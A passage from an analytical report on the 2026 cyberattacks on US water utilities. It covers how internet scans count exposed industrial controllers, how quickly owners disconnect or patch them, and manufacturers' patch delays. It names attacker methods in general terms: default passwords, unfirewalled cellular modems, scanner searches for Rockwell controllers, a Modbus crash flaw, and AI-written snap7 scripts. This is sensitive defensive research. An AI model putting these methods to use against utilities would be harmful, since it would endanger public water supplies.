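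*The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits quick manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding. This assessment is fair for Minnesota but too generous for the country as a whole, since the FBI had reports of flooding.

The attackers' choices also limited the harm. When a controller drops off the network, staff notice and investigate. The altered project file in the July update was designed to avoid alerting them, and at least one utility found changed control logic at several of its sites that month. Altering logic to do damage requires understanding each plant's program, which takes far more skill and time than changing a password at 100 sites. OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT for reconnaissance and debugging code. AI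 tools could plausibly reduce the work of altering logic, and if they do, the mild outcome of July 2026 is a weak guide to how much harm the next attack through the same open modems would cause.

### How firm the attribution to Iran is

The attribution of the spring campaign is firm. Seven federal bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran, though they do not say that this group is CyberAv3ngers.

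Attribution is weaker for the July attacks. The federal notices of 30 July name no country. A day later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cited several US officials as saying that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a memo circulated in the water industry also mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about Minnesota. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's incompetence, without offering evidence. The government had still not officially named anyone when McLaughlin's article appeared on 12 August.

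CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility for the attacks, according to Shah. The claim is weak evidence by itself, because researchers have found that the group fabricated several claims from 2020 to 2022. The method doesn't reliably identify the group either, since Tenable reports that more than 60 affiliated groups have adopted the same techniques.

Later research has somewhat strengthened the case against Iran, which is the most likely culprit for what happened in July, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial or secret. On 30 November Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building servers and software for tampering with several makers' controllers, and that its targets included American water utilities. ThreatRoundup's summary of the work, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026),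 adds that the group never needed an unpublished flaw to get in, because the controllers were simply reachable. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reported on 4 December that Iran-linked hackers were targeting the sector again.

### Why small utilities are slow

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (Akoto, 2026). Roughly 50,000 serve the same residents all year, and the rest supply places such as schools and campsites. A large electricity company can order one change across hundreds of substations, but making the same change across water systems takes thousands of separate decisions by town councils and part-time boards, many of which have no computer security staff.

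Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR in 2025 that it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. Operators like him also deal with storms, broken pumps and squirrels that chew through wires.

Short staffing is also why many of the connections exist. An operator with a dozen sites can check a distant tank from home, get an alarm at night, or let a vendor diagnose a fault remotely. Taking the PLC off the internet ends this remote access unless the utility pays for a gateway or VPN and somebody maintains it. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept remote technology out of his plant because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise.

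According to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026), the PLCs that attackers found in July were most often wired directly to a cellular modem, many with no firewall in between. Operators, vendors and integrators (the contractors who design and install control systems) had installed these modems over the years. Some are not in any inventory, and a utility that scans its own address range won't find them because they use a phone company's addresses. CISA therefore asked even utilities with mature security programmes to check their external connections again. On 21 August it published instructions for finding exposed equipment, more than four months after the advisory that told owners to disconnect it.

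Integrators spread the problem because they tend to install the same set-up for every customer. The FBI and EPA saw similar network set-ups, supplied by third parties, at several of the July victims, so an attacker who worked out how to get into one could reuse the method at the next. Suppliers can also be a risk themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks* reports that Micro-Comm, which serves the water sector, suffered a data breach and recommended that its customers change their passwords. But an integrator that corrects its standard set-up and goes back to fix it for old customers could secure dozens of towns that would never have acted alone.

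It is also unclear how many utilities receive the warnings. WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre, has about 400 members. That is under one per cent of the systems that serve residents all year, although its big-city members supply a much larger share of the population. The EPA offers free assessments, technical help and training, but utilities have to know about them and have time to use them. State officials told NPR that recent cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce have made support harder to get.

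### Did the sector learn?

A harsh reading is that earlier attacks and warnings did not get water utilities to secure their systems. Utilities had heard about weak remote logins in 2021, default passwords in 2023, exposed screens in 2024 and exposed PLCs in April 2026, and in July attackers still found devices with the factory login. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't recall so many targets being hit at once with effects on operations, and he doubts that another attack will bring the change that earlier ones did not.

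The milder reading is that some utilities learned from earlier attacks and attackers found those that had not. The roughly 100 targeted systems are about 0.2 per cent of the 50,000 that serve residents all year. Attackers who find victims by scanning the internet can hit only exposed systems, so a list of victims leaves out the utilities that unplugged their modems after Aliquippa.

The number of victims does not show how quickly owners secured their controllers. Suppose that 3,900 controllers were exposed in April, about as many Rockwell devices as Censys counted in the United States that month, across all industries. If owners had reacted very quickly and secured half of the remaining ones every 30 days, about 300 would still have been exposed on 26 July. If it had taken them a year to secure half, about 3,160 would have been. Either way, the attackers would have had more than enough targets.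 The 0.2 per cent figure does not show how quickly owners reacted either, because many systems, like Huston's plant, were never connected and so had no exposed controllers to secure.

The remainder probably wasn't limited to tiny, careless towns. Plymouth and Clayton County are sizeable utilities, and CISA found attackers targeting water entities of all sizes. In such places the obstacle was more likely a forgotten modem than indifference, and another warning does little if the owner doesn't know the device exists.

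Water systems still seem to have been hardened unevenly. Some owners evidently acted, and the same trick could keep working even if only a few hundred did not. That is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who can scan the whole country in a day can find the exposed devices whatever the average utility has done. Each new modem that a contractor installs without a firewall adds to their number. Measuring how quickly that number is shrinking, if it is shrinking at all, requires counting exposed devices before and after each warning.

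## Internet scans: how quickly exposed devices are secured

For more than a decade, search engines for connected equipment have recorded which industrial devices respond on the public internet. Comparing their records from before and after a warning is the most direct way to measure how fast owners take devices offline. Scans show almost nothing about the firewalls and procedures inside a plant. The counts also need careful reading, because published totals for exposed industrial equipment range from 68,000 to nearly 20 million.

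### How a scan finds a controller

Each internet address has numbered ports that lead to different programs. Scanning companies such as Shodan and Censys work through the roughly four billion addresses of the older numbering system (IPv4) and send messages to the ports that industrial protocols normally use. Rockwell Automation's PLCs, for example, use a protocol called EtherNet/IP on port 44818. When a scanner requests identification, the PLC returns its maker, model, serial number and firmware version without requiring a password. Firmware is the built-in software that a patch replaces. The company stores this reply, known as a banner, and subscribers, whether researchers or attackers, can search the stored banners without contacting the device.

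Other protocols reveal less. Rodda and Mavroudis found that only about a fifth of exposed Modbus devices returned any identification, and nearly all of the devices that did left out the firmware version. A scan can therefore show that a Modbus device is online, but rarely whether its owner has patched it. Operator screens used to be hard to find because somebody had to look at each screenshot. Shodan now takes screenshots of unprotected remote desktops, labels the industrial ones with image recognition and reads the text on them, so a subscriber can search for screens that contain the word "Flow".

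An open port alone doesn't prove that an address belongs to an industrial device. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) reports that Shodan listed 55,989 addresses with port 44818 open on 10 June 2019, but only 8,501 of the replies could be read as EtherNet/IP. Scans also miss devices. At the time, Shodan and Censys checked only the standard port for each protocol in the study, and earlier research had found about half of the devices using BACnet, a building automation protocol, on other ports. Internet scans also don't reach equipment on a phone company's private network.

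### Why the totals differ

Rodda and Mavroudis found their 68,243 devices by searching Shodan for 15 protocols. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) searched for 17 protocols in Censys data that covers every port, and found about 150,000 addresses. The two teams searched for nearly the same number of protocols, so much of the difference probably comes from where and how they looked.

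Other counts based on similar methods are close to this. Censys found more than 145,000 exposed systems in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*, which also gives a lower figure from Shodan. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) now puts the count at roughly 134,000. Bitsight, another security company, monitors 15 protocols and detected about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to a summary of its report in Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026).

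The figure of nearly 20 million comes from Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026), which describes research with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory on data from 2024. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* gives the exact number as 19,633,628 devices and services, including remote access portals and building automation servers. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* reports that they were on about 1.77 million addresses, or about eleven per address. Counting services quickly inflates the total, since one controller cabinet can offer several.

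Palo Alto Networks also described a 332 per cent surge, from 6 million devices in 2023 to 20 million in 2024. Those totals give an increase of about 230 per cent, because 332 per cent is the 2024 total as a percentage of the 2023 total. Newly connected machines are unlikely to explain all of even the smaller increase, since raw observations of exposed equipment rose by only 138 per cent. The researchers probably got better at identifying the devices they observed.

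| Count | Period | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | published 2025 | devices, 15 protocols, Shodan | 68,243 |
| Censys, via SecurityWeek | 2024 | systems | over 145,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024–25 | addresses, 17 protocols, all ports, decoys included | about 150,000 |
| Bitsight, via Positive Technologies | monthly average, 2025 | devices, 15 protocols | about 170,000 |
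| Censys | 2026 | hosts (addresses) | about 134,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2024 | devices and services, including access portals | 19.6 million |

The long-run trend is discouraging. Dodson and colleagues collected earlier studies that had found about 8,000 exposed devices in 2011, 13,500 in 2014 and 60,000 in 2016, and put the number at about 100,000 in 2020. Better scanning explains some of that growth, but they also found new controllers with the latest firmware among the exposed devices, so owners and installers were still connecting equipment ten years after Stuxnet. Growth then seems to have stopped, and the number stayed well below the 200,000 that Bitsight had forecast. Umbelino (2026), who works for Bitsight, doubts in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* that the years of warnings have worked yet.

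Some of the devices in these totals are researchers' decoys, known as honeypots. Mladenov and colleagues looked for known decoy software, addresses at hosting companies, and machines with an implausible number of open ports. They classed about 15 per cent of the industrial addresses as likely decoys in April 2024 and 25 per cent in January 2025. For some protocols the share reached 92 per cent. If the total stayed at 150,000 over those nine months, the number of real devices fell from about 127,000 to 113,000, and a count that included decoys would not have shown the drop.

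### Counting one manufacturer's controllers

Calculating a half-life requires counting one kind of device the same way at least twice. The data on Rockwell's controllers, the targets of the 2026 attacks on American water systems, come closest to meeting this requirement. But published counts from the same few days differ widely, and *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) tries to explain why.

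Censys counted 2,945 exposed Rockwell devices in the United States on 30 July. Adrian Cheek of the security company Flare found 1,610 by searching Shodan for the product name. He attributed the gap to differences in what the two search engines cover and how they interpret devices' replies, but the wording of the search probably matters more. When the security company Forescout searched Shodan for the vendor's identification text on 3 August, it found 2,844 devices in the United States, within four per cent of the Censys figure.

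Counts also depend on how long the search lasts. After removing decoys, Cheek found 1,512 controllers at a single point in time and 2,810 over a month. For the same reason, Team Cymru's *Industrial Cybersecurity Risks from Internet-Exposed ICS Devices* counted 6,653 Rockwell addresses worldwide over all of January 2026, while single-day counts by Censys and Forescout that year ranged from about 4,100 to 5,200. Changing addresses explain little of the gap, since only 28 of the 2,623 devices that Cheek could identify by serial number and model appeared at more than one address. Many controllers are online only some of the time. An attacker who keeps searching for a month can find nearly twice as many as one who looks once, and an owner who checks once may wrongly conclude that nothing is exposed.

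There are also fewer sites than addresses. Cheek grouped a sample of 434 American addresses into 285 probable installations because many were consecutive, including 19 in a row with identical services. At that ratio, the 2,945 addresses represent about 1,900 sites. Roughly a third of the addresses belong to cellular modems that pass traffic on to a controller. At least 57 devices in Cheek's own collection were decoys, 42 of them with the same made-up serial number. Rockwell's oldest controllers use a different protocol on another port, and 34 of the 41 that Cheek found there were missing from the main count.

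These errors distort a half-life less than a total, because the half-life depends on the ratio of two counts. The errors cancel if both counts include the same proportion of decoys and double-counted sites, but not if the search engine changes its methods between counts or the proportion of decoys grows.

### Three half-lives

The formula for the exposure half-life can be rearranged to give *h* from two counts, S0 at the start and S after time *t*:

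h = t · ln 2 / ln(S0 / S)

Forescout recorded the slowest declines. It counted 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers in March 2020, the highest number in its record, and 4,169 in June 2026, the lowest. The number fell by 47 per cent in six and a quarter years, which gives a half-life of 6.9 years. In that time Rockwell published at least two notices, in May 2024 and March 2026, telling customers not to put controllers directly on the internet. An earlier Forescout study covered all exposed industrial equipment over seven years. According to FutureCIO's *Forescout warns against security threats to exposed critical infrastructure* (2024), the numbers fell by 47 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Canada, which gives half-lives of about 7.6 and 8.1 years. Declines at about this rate seem to be normal for North America.

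Censys counted 5,219 exposed devices worldwide on 7 April 2026, the day of a federal advisory on Iranian attacks (*Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs*, 2026), and 4,148 on 30 July (*CISA Alert*, 2026). It used the same published search both times. A fall of 21 per cent in 114 days gives a half-life of about 11 months. The US count fell from 3,891 to 2,945, a half-life of about nine months.

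The fastest figure comes from a case in which someone contacted the owners. In October 2024 Censys researchers noticed web servers with "SCADA" in their security certificates. The servers ran one company's browser-based HMI software, and the page titles gave the owner and the location. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes 399 such systems, nearly all evidently at American water facilities. Of the 399, 95 required a login, 264 let any visitor read the screens, and 40 let any visitor operate the controls.

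On 8 October the researchers gave the list to the EPA, which focused on the 304 systems without proper protection and assigned them to its regional offices. The researchers also told the manufacturer, which replied politely but made no commitment. After the EPA contacted it too, the manufacturer began helping its customers, some of whom also got multi-factor login. The EPA confirmed that 24 per cent of the systems were protected after nine days, and 58 per cent by mid-November. Those figures imply half-lives of 23 and 30 days for the unprotected systems.

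| Devices | First count | Later count | Time between | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell controllers worldwide (Forescout) | 7,814 | 4,169 | 6¼ years | 6.9 years |
| Rockwell controllers worldwide, after the April advisory (Censys) | 5,219 | 4,148 | 114 days | about 11 months |
| Unprotected water HMIs, owners contacted (Censys) | 304 | about 128 | about 38 days | about 30 days |

### Contacted owners and warned owners

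By these figures, the owners whom the EPA and the manufacturer contacted acted about 11 times as fast as those who had only a public warning, and more than 80 times as fast as the long-run pace. This suggests a policy of finding owners and calling them, though the three groups also differ in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

The number of exposed devices depends on both how many owners remove and how many new ones they or their contractors add. Forescout's two figures would be the same if owners had secured half of their exposed controllers every two years while installers connected about 1,300 new ones a year. The 6.9 years is therefore the half-life of the exposed population, and the typical controller may come offline sooner.

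New devices cannot explain the whole difference, though, and owners who had only the advisory were in fact slower to act. If owners warned in April had also acted with a half-life of 30 days, installers would have had to connect about 94 new Rockwell controllers every day for the count to stand at 4,148 by the end of July. That would be some 10,700 in all, twice the number exposed to begin with. There is no sign of this in the scans. Cheek saw the daily population change by about one per cent, and Dodson and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the Rockwell controllers they tracked stayed online for more than a year.

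The HMI owners had other advantages besides being contacted. All their systems ran one product from one manufacturer, which could walk each customer through the same steps. The fix could be as simple as turning on a login, whereas the owner of an exposed PLC has to disconnect it and find another way to reach a distant pump. Most important, the researchers could identify the owners. About 70 per cent of the exposed industrial hosts that Censys finds are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration record often names a phone company such as Verizon instead of the owner, so researchers don't know whom to call. There was also no comparison group of similar systems whose owners were not contacted, so it is unknown how many systems would have gone offline anyway.

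Progress also slowed. The half-life of the unprotected systems was 23 days at first, 34 days in the next period, which ended in mid-November, and roughly nine weeks from then until May 2025, when fewer than 20 remained. The last count comes from Censys, whose researchers searched for the certificate and page titles because a system can get a new address after a power cut and appear to have gone offline. By then, owners had secured about 94 per cent of the systems in seven months, an excellent result for this sector, but the remainder would still be enough for an attacker seeking publicity.

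The public warning in April may have achieved more than the 11 months suggest. At Forescout's long-run pace, the number of exposed devices would have fallen by about 3 per cent between April and July. It fell by 24 per cent in the United States, where the agencies had directed their advisory, and by 9 per cent elsewhere, as one would expect if the warning worked. Attacks also removed some devices. In late July attackers knocked controllers off the network by changing the controllers' addresses, and some towns unplugged their modems in response. But only about 100 water systems were targeted that month, so this can account for only a small part of the 946 American devices that disappeared.

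Cheek is more cautious and notes that repairs, intermittent connections or a change in the scanner's coverage could each explain a difference between two snapshots. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a fall of 24 per cent when the daily variation is one per cent, but a change in coverage remains possible. Another reason for doubt is that Forescout's count stood at 4,407 on 3 August, 238 above its June low, even though the attacks had been national news for a week. Measured to August, the long-run half-life is 7.8 years. The figure of 6.9 years is measured from the highest count in the record to the lowest, so it is the fastest estimate the data allow.

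Direct contact probably speeds up repairs a great deal when someone can identify the owner and a manufacturer can help. Its effect is unknown for anonymous controllers behind cellular modems, the devices attackers targeted in 2026.

The value of a faster response also depends on how quickly the attacker can act. After a week, about 85 per cent of a group with a half-life of 30 days is still open, compared with 99 per cent of a group with a half-life of 11 months. An attacker who can use AI to go from a list of addresses to a working attack within a week would find plenty of targets in either group. Contact made a large difference against an attacker who needs seven months. About 6 per cent of the HMIs were still open by then, compared with 64 per cent if they had been secured at the speed of the warned owners.

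### Patches on devices that stay online

Owners who need a device online may patch it instead of disconnecting it. Some protocols reveal the firmware version, so scans can show how often owners patch.

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the largest attempt to measure how quickly exposed devices are secured. It followed more than 100,000 of them through three years of Shodan data. Two published abstracts of the work give different figures for its main result. The abstract for a 2017 conference reports that fewer than 30 per cent of the devices moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure, while the other puts the share at about 50 per cent. The first figure implies a half-life of more than 117 days and the second a half-life of 60 days. Neither abstract explains the difference. The lower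 figure is safer to use because later work that followed individual devices found far less patching than either.

Dodson and colleagues later used records from December 2015 to March 2020 to follow more than 10,000 devices and note each firmware change. They identified Rockwell and Siemens PLCs by serial number, and Tridium building controllers by a name the owner enters. They saw at least one update on 1.8 per cent of the Rockwell devices and 0.5 per cent of the Siemens devices. For Tridium the share was 22 per cent in Shodan's data and 30 per cent in Censys's. They suggest that building controllers are easier to test after an update because they sit at the centre of a system, and that one maintenance contract often covers the whole building. A sample with many building controllers would therefore show faster patching, which may account for some of the gap between their results and those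 of Wang and colleagues.

Owners also replaced about 5 per cent of the Rockwell controllers, mostly with ones that had newer firmware. Updates and replacements together covered at most 6.8 per cent of the controllers. If the average controller was visible to the scans for two years, the half-life is about 20 years, and if it was visible for all four, nearly 40. These estimates are rough, and replacements are easy to miss in such data. Still, the half-life for patching exposed PLCs appears to be decades, so the dispute over 30 or 50 per cent in two months matters little by comparison.

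Decoys may have affected Wang and colleagues' result. According to Mladenov and colleagues, Wang's team relied on Shodan's own score to identify decoys and found 1,174 among about 102,000 addresses, or about one per cent. Decoys were probably rarer then than in 2025, but any that the team missed would look like devices that are never patched, since there is usually no reason to change a decoy's version number.

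Wang and colleagues also used their data to build a forecasting model, a variation on the Bass diffusion model, which economists use to predict sales of new products. If F is the share of owners who have patched, the basic model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *p* measures how readily owners act on the announcement itself, and *q* how much more readily they act once others have. A water utility may wait, for example, until its integrator has installed the patch safely for another customer. If *q* is zero, the model reduces to a constant half-life of ln 2 / *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.02 per month, so that 2 per cent of the remaining owners patch each month without the influence of others. Half will have patched after 35 months if *q* is zero, or after 16 months if *q* is 0.1 per month. With imitation at that level, patching starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.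 Repairs in the HMI case were instead fastest at the start, as one would expect when the push comes from outside and the most willing owners respond first.

Some owners leave known flaws unpatched for years. In January 2018 a memory error in Rockwell's MicroLogix 1400 controller (CVE-2017-16740) became public. An attacker can trigger it with a crafted Modbus message to crash the controller and possibly run code on it. More than seven years later, Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 exposed controllers with firmware old enough to be vulnerable. Nearly 200 lacked the July 2021 patch for a similar flaw, and Rockwell was still offering a vulnerable version for download. Siemens owners did better, with about half of the devices unpatched.

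A case from 2015 suggests that owners were no faster then. Researchers found 143 Honeywell building controllers online with a serious flaw. Honeywell had a fix by 10 March, and the US government published an advisory on 17 March. By 8 June only three companies had installed the fix, SecurityWeek reported. Another 46 systems were no longer at their earlier addresses, though some may only have moved.

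In August 2026, Forescout looked for exposed Rockwell controllers in the cities under attack and found 22. Of these, 19 still had firmware versions affected by CVE-2017-16740, eight and a half years after the flaw was disclosed. Fifteen of the 22 were in Eagan, Minnesota, and probably belong to one owner, because they had neighbouring addresses, similar serial numbers and largely uniform firmware. The count of 19 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since it may reflect the decisions of only a handful of organisations.

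The locations are uncertain too, because 19 of the 22 were on one mobile network, and Cheek warns that the apparent location of a cellular device is often that of the phone company's equipment. Forescout inferred the flaw from the version number alone and did not confirm that Modbus, which an attacker would need, was switched on. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems*. They found more than 13,000 exposed controllers, almost all with at least one known vulnerability, but many flaws depend on settings that a scan does not show.

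There is no evidence that the July 2026 attackers used this flaw or any other, and the effects utilities reported did not require one.

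## Manufacturers' records: patches and the service life of controllers

Scans show only the last step of a repair, when a device's firmware changes or fails to change. Before that, someone has to find and report the flaw, the manufacturer has to write a fix, and the plant has to test it and wait for an outage. Manufacturers' advisories and release notes give dates for some of these steps. Their product notices also show how long they sell and support a controller, which matters most for equipment that no patch can secure.

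### Years before anyone reports the flaw

Thomas, Gardiner and colleagues (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured how long flaws in Siemens industrial devices had existed before they became public. They identified the firmware versions affected by each of 207 CVE entries and found release dates for 165 of the entries. On average, 5.2 years passed between the release of a flawed product and the publication of the flaw. Many entries cover several versions, and the average is 3.8 years counting from the newest affected version and 6.6 counting from the oldest.

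Serious flaws were not disclosed any sooner than minor ones, and neither were flaws that should be easy to notice. Missing or weak access controls, for example, took more than 2,000 days on average. These figures include any time Siemens spent on a fix before publishing. They also cover only Siemens, which had more recorded flaws than any competitor, partly because it sells so much and searches for flaws harder than most manufacturers.

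This period comes before the window of exposure, which starts with discovery, but an attacker may make that discovery, as with the Triton malware. It also means that a newly published flaw usually affects equipment that plants installed years ago. By Forescout's count, the number of vulnerabilities covered by the US government's industrial advisories rose from 103 in 2011 to 2,155 in 2025, or about 41 a week.

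### From report to patch

Siemens took until 2012 to stop its equipment from loading unchecked program libraries, a weakness that Stuxnet had made public in 2010. *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (Pauna and Moulinos, 2013), a study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes this case and reports that fewer than half of 364 publicly recorded industrial flaws had a patch in January 2012. It also reports that in 2011 about 60 per cent of patches failed to fix the flaw they were meant for.

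The study quotes both figures from specialists in footnotes and gives no method for either, so they are rough. If they applied to the same set of flaws, fewer than one flaw in five had a patch that worked, and an owner could reasonably doubt that patching was worth an outage.

The best measurement of how quickly manufacturers release patches covers 2015 and 2016. The security company Trend Micro and its Zero Day Initiative, which buys unpublished flaws from researchers, analysed hundreds of flaws in operator screens and related software. Manufacturers took about 150 days on average to release a patch, barely better than four years earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days*. Some small firms took a week, while ABB and GE averaged more than 220 days.

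Infosecurity Magazine's *SCADA HMI Devs Take 150 Days to Release Patches* gives the exact average time to release a patch as 146 days, compared with 116 for companies such as Microsoft and Adobe and 189 for makers of business software such as IBM. Manufacturers' delay in releasing patches therefore doesn't set industrial plants apart from other software users.

Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement on recent data, and public records are too incomplete to do so for the flaws that matter most, those attackers are known to have used. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) assembled machine-readable records on 3,756 such flaws of all kinds. None gave the date the manufacturer received the report, and only 590 gave a date for the patch. The little recent evidence on industrial products is anecdotal. Dragos reports that in several investigations it told manufacturers about flaws attackers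 were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere.

### Advisories without a patch

In its review of 2025, Dragos (2026) found that 26 per cent of advisories came with neither a patch nor a mitigation. A mitigation is advice that lowers the risk without removing the flaw, such as closing a port. The figure is 25 per cent in *Launched*, Dragos' blog post about the same review. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by the security company Kaspersky Lab, which found that manufacturers had patched or otherwise resolved 85 per cent of industrial flaws, and had not fixed 6 per cent because the product was off the market or out of support.

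These figures, from over half in 2012 to a quarter in 2025 with a better year in between, can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The 2012 count covered only patches, whereas Dragos also counts an advisory as answered if it contains a mitigation. The share of 2025 advisories without a patch is therefore at least a quarter and probably higher. Manufacturers have most likely improved since 2012, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from these sources.

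Owners who cannot patch often have to find a good substitute themselves. Dragos wrote its own mitigations for 52 per cent of the advisories. It sells such advice, so it may judge manufacturers' advice strictly, but independent researchers found something similar. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) covers all 1,391 entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Only 13 per cent came with specific instructions for owners who could not install the patch. In 70 per cent of cases the manufacturer had published an advisory that offered no alternative to patching.

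Only two of those entries were specifically for industrial control software. Most concerned Windows, browsers, firewalls and similar products, which also run in control rooms. The researchers used a language model to sort the products and estimated that about 65 per cent could plausibly be found in a plant. The makers write these products for offices, where customers can simply install updates.

Shared components cause the same trouble in industrial products. Monitum OT's *The week in industrial cyber security, Week 49, 2026 (30 Nov–6 Dec)* (2026) listed ABB gateways as affected by flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and in a program for reading disks. Attackers were already using at least some of these flaws, though not necessarily against ABB's gateways, and ABB had no fix yet.

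### From patch to plant

The owner first has to learn that the patch exists and applies to the equipment. Thomas and colleagues found that for 34 of the 207 Siemens flaws they studied, the machine-readable list of affected products left out devices that the written description included. Software that checks only that list would not have alerted owners of the omitted devices. CISA's advisories are not a complete substitute, since Forescout found that they covered only 22 per cent of the industrial flaws that manufacturers and national response teams published in 2025, down from 58 per cent the year before.

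The plant then tests the patch itself, because manufacturers test on a typical reference system and the plant will have other software and its own settings. Pauna and Moulinos estimate that this testing takes days or even weeks. A system with a safety certificate may need a new one after patching, and an owner who installs a patch without the manufacturer's agreement can lose the warranty. Testing also adds a security risk. A skilled reader can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, and the more people who handle the patch before installation, the greater the chance that an attacker does this.

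Manufacturers told ENISA that customers installed patches every six to twelve months because more frequent patching cost too much. Some owners deliberately run older firmware so that others find the faults in new versions first. According to Thomas and colleagues, staying two versions behind on Siemens's S7-1500 controllers means a lag of over six months, and staying three behind can mean a year.

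If a plant installs patches at every outage, a patch released at a random time is installed after an average delay of half the interval between outages. That is roughly three months with two outages a year and six months with one.

| Stage | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw on the market, not yet public | 5.2 years on average | Siemens devices, Thomas and colleagues |
| Report to patch | 146 days on average | operator-screen software, 2015–16, Trend Micro |
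| Testing at the plant | days to weeks; say 3 weeks | Pauna and Moulinos |
| Waiting for an outage | 3 to 6 months on average | calculated from patch rounds every 6 to 12 months |
| Installation | often never | Dodson and colleagues' scans of exposed controllers |

This plant needs between eight and a half and eleven and a half months to repair a flaw after it is reported. The manufacturer takes roughly five of those months. The estimate combines figures from different products and decades, and it assumes that the plant does everything right. The scans suggest that most owners of exposed PLCs never reach the last step in the table.

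### Two days and twenty-four days

According to a Dragos (2026) briefing for manufacturers, a group that Dragos calls Sylvanite exploited flaws in Ivanti's VPN equipment within 48 hours of their disclosure. Sylvanite, which Dragos began tracking in 2025, specialises in breaking in and passing the access on to others. It passed access to its victims to Voltzite, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found in American utilities.

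Installing a patch the day it came out would sometimes have been too late. Dragos reports in its profile of the group, *SYLVANITE*, that in several cases the group broke in before the manufacturer had issued a patch. Ivanti disclosed two other VPN flaws on 8 January 2025, and Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025) reported the same day, in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation*, that investigators at Mandiant had already found attackers exploiting Ivanti's equipment.

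Dragos found that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit (attack code that anyone can download) was 24 days in 2025, according to Sivesind (2026) in *OT/ICS Report*.

If a patch comes out on the day of disclosure, testing takes three weeks, and plants' outages fall evenly over a six-month cycle, no plant will have patched by day 2. By day 24, only plants with an outage in the previous three days will have patched, which is 3/182 of the total, or 1.6 per cent. On this schedule, it makes almost no difference whether an attacker needs two days or twenty-four to exploit the flaw.

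By the same calculation, about 13 per cent of plants would have patched by day 24 if testing took one day instead of three weeks. If testing still took three weeks but outages came every month, the share would be 10 per cent. With both changes it would be 77 per cent. Faster testing does little for a plant that can stop only twice a year, unless it can patch while running.

The comparison is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. The 48-hour attacks were on VPN equipment at the edge of the network, which an owner can usually restart without stopping a pump, so they should be compared with how fast the owner patches office equipment. Attackers who breach the edge also still have to reach the controllers. When attackers broke into an American utility through another Ivanti product in May 2025, they stole login details and used them to move around the internal network. Because the neighbouring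 networks had kept no records, investigators could not tell whether the attackers had headed for the control systems, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

Attackers also use few of the flaws that become public. The security firm EmberOT counted 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, and found confirmed real-world use of 29, or 1.3 per cent (*ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation*, press release, 2026). Dragos judged that only 2 or 3 per cent of the flaws it assessed in 2025 needed action at once, that 27 per cent would probably never need any, and that the remaining 71 per cent could wait for the next maintenance round or for some other protection. An owner who ranks flaws well can therefore do most of the useful patching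 with a small part of the effort needed to patch everything.

That sorting depends on attack code staying scarce. Attackers presumably ignore most industrial flaws partly because writing an exploit for an obscure controller takes time and rare knowledge, and other ways in are easier. If AI tools make exploits quick and easy to write, the 1.3 per cent becomes a poor guide to which flaws can safely wait.

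### A patched controller still obeys

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to interfere with Siemens's S7 controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes how the attackers find controllers through internet scanning services and then use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring software. The scripts use snap7, a free programming library for S7comm, the protocol Siemens controllers use to exchange data. This lets the attackers read and change a controller's memory, settings and program.

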